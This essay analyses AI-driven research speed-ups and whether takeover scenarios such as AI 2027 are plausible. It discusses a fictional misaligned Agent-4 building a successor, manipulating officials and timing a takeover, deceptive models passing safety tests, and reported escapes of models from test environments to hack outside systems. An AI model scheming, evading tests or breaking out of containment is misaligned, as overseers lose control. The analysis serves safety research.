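AI companies publish several figures on how much of their research AI does, and most of them measure code. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The multiple was over 45 by the third quarter, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

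METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that eight times as much code implies more than twice as much research per person, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with him. The eightfold figure counts finished code rather than the speed of writing it, so it is not the a in the bottleneck formula. If every project needed as much code as before, eight times as much code would mean eight times as many projects. The gain is smaller if researchers now use more code on each project because it is so easy to produce.

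Anthropic's estimate of how much work AI leads bears more directly on taste. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

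The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and those ratings may be too generous. On Epoch's scale, AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person corrects its course and approves the result. A model could therefore lead a great deal of work without ever choosing a research direction. If AI took over the easily checked work first, the share it leads could rise quickly and then slow down once mostly judgment remained, which would make Todd's extrapolation too optimistic.

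The figure also doesn't explain a tenfold gain in labor. If Claude had instantly done 26% of what researchers used to do, the formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Most of the gain would have to come from work that people still led, or from new work that nobody had time for before.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. METR (2026) had earlier found that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Official statements can be cautious. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and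 considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organizational investment. The bottleneck formula predicts this lack of speed-up if writing code was never the slowest part of the work, or if supervising the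 models takes up much of the time they save.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, sounded more impressed a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He may have been referring to newer models than the October figures cover, or counting help that doesn't show up as faster progress on the index. His interview remark is also much weaker evidence than a measured trend. He could have meant better code, better training data or better ideas, and only better ideas would mean that Google's models had begun to acquire research taste.

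## Do fast takeover scenarios depend mainly on verifiable work?

The early stages of a fast takeover scenario depend mostly on work that a program can check, such as coding and small AI experiments, while the later stages depend on political judgment and on plans that nobody can rehearse. The plausibility of the whole scenario depends largely on whether AI that had automated AI research would soon acquire good judgment about everything else.

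### The steps in *AI 2027*

The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which a fictional US company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Its models become especially good at this partly because the company makes it a priority and has plenty of its own code to train them on, and partly because automatic feedback is easy to get in coding.

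By March 2027, a model called Agent-3 writes code better than any person. Its successor, Agent-4, is better than people at all AI research, but secretly has its own goals and designs Agent-5 to serve them. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials and directs a huge industrial build-up. In the ending where OpenBrain doesn't slow down, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

The dates in the table come from the scenario. The verdicts apply Wei's conditions for an easy check to each step.

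| Step | Date | Easy to check? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | March 2027 | Mostly | Tests and benchmarks can grade most of the code |
| Hacking and network security | From early 2027 | Mostly | A break-in works or fails, though it is harder to confirm that nobody noticed |
| Automating AI research | August 2027 | Partly | A program can score small experiments, but not the choice of direction |
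| Building a successor with the AI's own goals | November 2027 | Mostly not | No known test shows what a new model will do once it has power |
| Winning officials' trust | Late 2027 | Partly | An approved request is visible at once, but lasting trust is not |
| Industrial build-up | 2028 | Mostly, but slowly | Anyone can count robots, but physical trials take time |
| A deal between the US and Chinese AIs | 2029 | Mostly not | Inspectors can count replaced chips but cannot read a model's goals |
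| Seizing control | 2030 | No | It happens once, and a failure could be final |

The industrial step needs less judgment than its scale suggests. In the scenario, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, in special zones where governments have waived most rules. Low output would reveal a badly designed factory, and the AI could correct the design. Such mistakes would delay the AI without exposing its goals.

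### From coding to research taste

Automating coding does not automate research. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a superhuman coder by its ability to carry out experiments, not to think of them or decide which to run first. In the group's *AI 2027* scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working 30 times as fast. This makes AI methods improve only four times as fast as before. Research taste remains hard to train in the scenario because feedback is slow and data is scarce, and in June 2027 removing every human researcher would still halve the pace of progress.

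OpenBrain closes the gap in two ways. Its models become good enough at judging subjective work for the company to train on their judgments. Its automated coders also build training environments in which a thousand copies of a model work together on a research problem and get higher scores for more impressive results. Rewarding impressive results is risky. Mahmoud and colleagues found that models trained against rubrics learned to raise the judge's scores without doing better work. This is probably the weakest step between automated coding and automated research.

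A rough calculation shows how much delay poor research taste might cause. According to a reader's comment on Interconnects, *AI 2027* assumes that people without AI help would need perhaps five years to get from superhuman coders to fully automated AI research. In the scenario this takes five months, which requires an average speed-up of 12. The speed-up rises from 4 in March to 10 in June and 25 in August. If poor taste held it at 4, the five years of work would take 15 months, a delay of 10 months. But if people would need 20 years to produce AI with good taste, it would still take five years with a fourfold speed-up.

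### The authors' latest forecasts

When *AI 2027* was published, the forecasts behind it had 2027 as the most likely single year for such AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%.

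On November 10, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. They now all expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029. The group now also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027.

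Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. They infer from it that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, in their most aggressive model, that speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. An error that large is a good reason to revise the forecast, but also to doubt the model.

The new dates depend heavily on research taste. If it keeps improving linearly at the recent rate, AI could replace the researchers by July or September 2027. The full model, adjusted to match METR's estimates of the current speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. That date is earlier partly because the model typically implies that AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That implication fits poorly with Newsroom America's report that METR's staff found no AI-designed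 evaluation useful.

Some direct evidence supports the assumption. The August update cites early results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tests of research taste. But the tests used verifiable tasks, where somebody already knew which choice was better. The same update raises the possibility that "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether models reason soundly and do what people want, will delay even the automation of coding.

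Others accept the forecast about AI research but doubt what would follow. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report is evidence only about automating AI research, not about whether automated researchers could quickly make AI that is better than people at everything else, which might require data from other fields or good performance on fuzzy tasks. This objection concerns the step in the scenario where the work goes from mostly checkable to mostly uncheckable. Paul Christiano is far more worried. Mowshowitz reports that in November Christiano predicted a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

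### Codebreaking and hacking

Some skills that would help an AI take control are easy to check. In cryptography, for example, anyone can test a recovered key or a forged signature in moments, at least on a small version of the system. Training and repeated attempts should therefore work well for these skills.

Results from 2026 fit this prediction. In July, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers should not be able to forge. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key, for example, reduces the work of breaking it from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

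The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find an attack on HAWK, a cryptographic algorithm that experts had reviewed for more than two years. It worked with one researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly managed the project. The attack used a symmetry that the reviewers had missed, so it required more than patient trial and error. One AI agent dismissed the idea as infeasible before another made it work. When results can be checked, a group of agents can succeed even if some of them judge badly.

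On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately discovered mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods now used to keep online communication secure. The flaws do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*), but Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed after a briefing from the US that the discovery was new and valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026).

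Breaking a cipher is far from enough to seize power. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) reports that the July findings compromised no system in use. An AI that could read secret messages would still have to decide which ones mattered and how to use them without revealing that it could read them.

Models have already broken into real systems, though no such plan has been found. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. DW reports that Anthropic then checked its own records and found three incidents in which a Claude model had left its test environment and breached an organization's systems. These cases suggest that a model can cause harm by hacking well before it has the judgment to run a long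 campaign.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to measure than most social skills, because a researcher can ask people's opinions before and after a conversation or count the money they donate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

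Persuading people without their noticing seems much harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

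The two studies are compatible, since AI can be very good at arguing openly for a position and still have little influence when it slips arguments into other conversations. The distinction matters because Agent-5 mostly works subtly, by slanting its advice and trading favors between politicians. But the officials in the scenario talk to Agent-5 for hours every day and ask it what to do, whereas the participants in the experiment discussed a policy only when it came up. Neither study tested whether an official would give an AI adviser more power.

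AI 2027 deliberately assumes little about persuasion. It says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because the case for trusting Agent-5 is plausible and many important people already believe it. If this reasoning is right, the political step requires only ordinary skill in an unusually favorable situation.

### Plans that nobody can rehearse

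Models would have few chances to practice a long campaign against human opponents. Nobody can rerun events with one decision changed, as Patel pointed out about elections, and opponents who notice a tactic will prepare for it next time. Models could practice against other models playing generals and ministers, but they might learn only what fools those models. Lee raised the same objection to simulated customers. Leading models also do poorly at much simpler long-term planning, such as running Bansal and colleagues' simulated wholesaler.

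People who expect slow diffusion can therefore object that a takeover requires reliable judgment in situations AI has never practiced, which is likely to be the ability it lacks longest. Even ordinary business use spreads gradually in one scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, because companies need extensive customization, security reviews and staff training before AI becomes useful to them. A takeover would be harder still, because people would try to stop it.

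The objection has some arithmetic behind it. Suppose a plan includes 20 decisions, and a bad mistake in any of them would lead people to shut the AI down. The plan's chance of success depends heavily on how reliable each decision is:

| Chance of getting each decision right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

An AI that was usually shrewd would probably fail to take over, but its chances would improve if people didn't act on the mistakes they noticed. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers find strong signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it anyway. If an AI had to make 20 decisions, got each one right 95% of the time, and was stopped by any mistake, it would succeed 36% of the time. If people ignored half of all mistakes, it would succeed 60% of the time.

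One reply to the objection is that AI research could produce the missing judgment. Agent-5 has little training outside AI research, but it can quickly teach itself other subjects from whatever material is available. Automated researchers could improve a model's learning efficiency without having any political judgment themselves, because learning efficiency is fairly easy to measure. A program can count how many examples a model needs to reach a certain score on an unfamiliar task. A model that learned as efficiently as a person might then need only a few years' worth of experience, which thousands of copies could gather quickly.

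But the measured tasks would still need scores, and politics has few. Faster learning doesn't help much if it never becomes clear which decision was the mistake. Tadepalli's objection therefore holds until somebody shows that models trained to learn quickly on checkable tasks also learn quickly where feedback is late and ambiguous.

Another reply is that an AI doesn't have to attempt anything difficult until it is almost sure to win. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said that its AIs are "not in a rush" and wait until they could survive without people. Agent-5 might already be able to stage a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down, so it keeps building power within the existing system. By 2030, AI controls the factories and the weapons, so defeating people takes little judgment.

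Patience reduces the number of risky decisions an AI has to make, but while it waits, researchers may discover its goals or replace it with a newer model. It would also have to judge how long to wait, which it cannot practice. Waiting also makes the scenario slower. More than two years pass between superhuman AI and the final takeover, which gives people time to notice something wrong if they are still looking.

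The reply that requires the least of the AI is that people may hand over control willingly. Lifland describes a world in which people still formally approve decisions but have little real power, because any country that didn't put AI in charge would fall behind one that did. Each person who gives up control could be acting reasonably, since a general who refuses automated weapons may lose to a rival who accepts them, and a minister who ignores good AI advice may lose an election.

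Slow diffusion partly answers this too, since organizations tend to keep people in charge of anything that fails unpredictably. But they might judge an AI's reliability by the decisions they can check. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's managers begin to trust Agent-3 after it builds a strong record on short-term decisions, though its habit of flattering people limits its usefulness where results are hard to evaluate. An AI with an excellent record on budgets and schedules could gain authority over long-term strategy without having shown that it is good at strategy or honest about it.

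### Why safety research may lag

Many safety researchers worry that automation will speed up work on AI's abilities more than work on its safety. Researchers can measure in minutes whether a change makes a model write faster code, but it is much harder for them to measure whether a model is aligned, meaning that it really has the goals its developers intended and will keep acting on them when it has more power or nobody is watching.

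Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is hiding its real goals. An honest model always passes the team's test, and a deceptive one recognizes the test and behaves well 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is deceptive is:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

The team has learned almost nothing from the model passing. Passing ten independent tests would lower the figure to about 8%, but the figure would stay near 18% if the model recognized all ten for the same reason.

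*AI 2027* contains the same problem. Agent-3 passes honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning questions, where researchers can tell true answers from false ones and train accordingly. On philosophical and political questions, it tells people what they want to hear. OpenBrain catches it lying less often as training goes on, but can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. People also need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one.

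The bottleneck formula shows how quickly capability research could get ahead of safety research. Suppose AI does 90% of capability research and 50% of safety research ten times faster. In one year, a company would then do 5.3 years' worth of capability research and 1.8 years' worth of safety research. These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The evidence that safety research is harder to automate is mixed. Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that when he tried to automate small safety projects, his biggest obstacle was that the models made poor choices or mistook bad results for good ones. But he presumed that his experience would carry over to capability research with cheap experiments. AI can also do well at safety work with a good benchmark, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The larger worries are deception that no benchmark detects and models that help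 design their own tests.

The asymmetry would be a problem for a misaligned AI too. Agent-4 has to make sure that Agent-5 will serve its goals, a task its own developers failed at with Agent-4. In the scenario, it has 300,000 superhuman researchers and eventually understands its own workings in detail. If alignment were hard to verify even for them, Agent-4 would risk creating a rival and might have reason to delay, which would slow the scenario without making Agent-4 any safer.

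### What defenders gain

The skills that help an attacker find a software flaw also help the owner find and fix it. In an open letter from August 2026, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the signatories argue that AI is already helping defenders repair weaknesses that have built up for years. They call this period "the defenders' window", although they expect more attacks and more complicated ones.

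Defenders gain an advantage if they search their own software for flaws before attackers do. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and the best available model can find 950 of them. If the owner fixes those 950, an attacker who later uses the same model may find almost nothing, because the remaining 50 are the ones it tends to miss. An attacker with a better model might find half of those 50. Defenders therefore benefit from early access to the strongest models. More than 40 security experts made a similar point in June 2026, complaining that a US government order restricting an Anthropic model had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

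December's cryptography findings show both the advantage and its limits. The companies found the weaknesses before releasing the models, warned the government, and could recommend standards that don't share the flaw. But replacing cryptography takes far longer than learning about a weakness in it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Hospitals and small companies with old equipment will probably need longer, and their systems will stay exposed until they are replaced.

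Defenders also have to trust the systems they use for defense. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives Agent-4 responsibility for its cybersecurity because no person or other model is as good at it, even though Agent-4 is the system OpenBrain should be guarding against. Machine-checked proofs reduce the need for trust, because a proof assistant accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. A company could let an untrusted model write secure software and verify the result with a small program that people understand. That could make it harder for Agent-4 to break out of a data center, but it wouldn't help a minister decide whether to follow Agent-5's advice.
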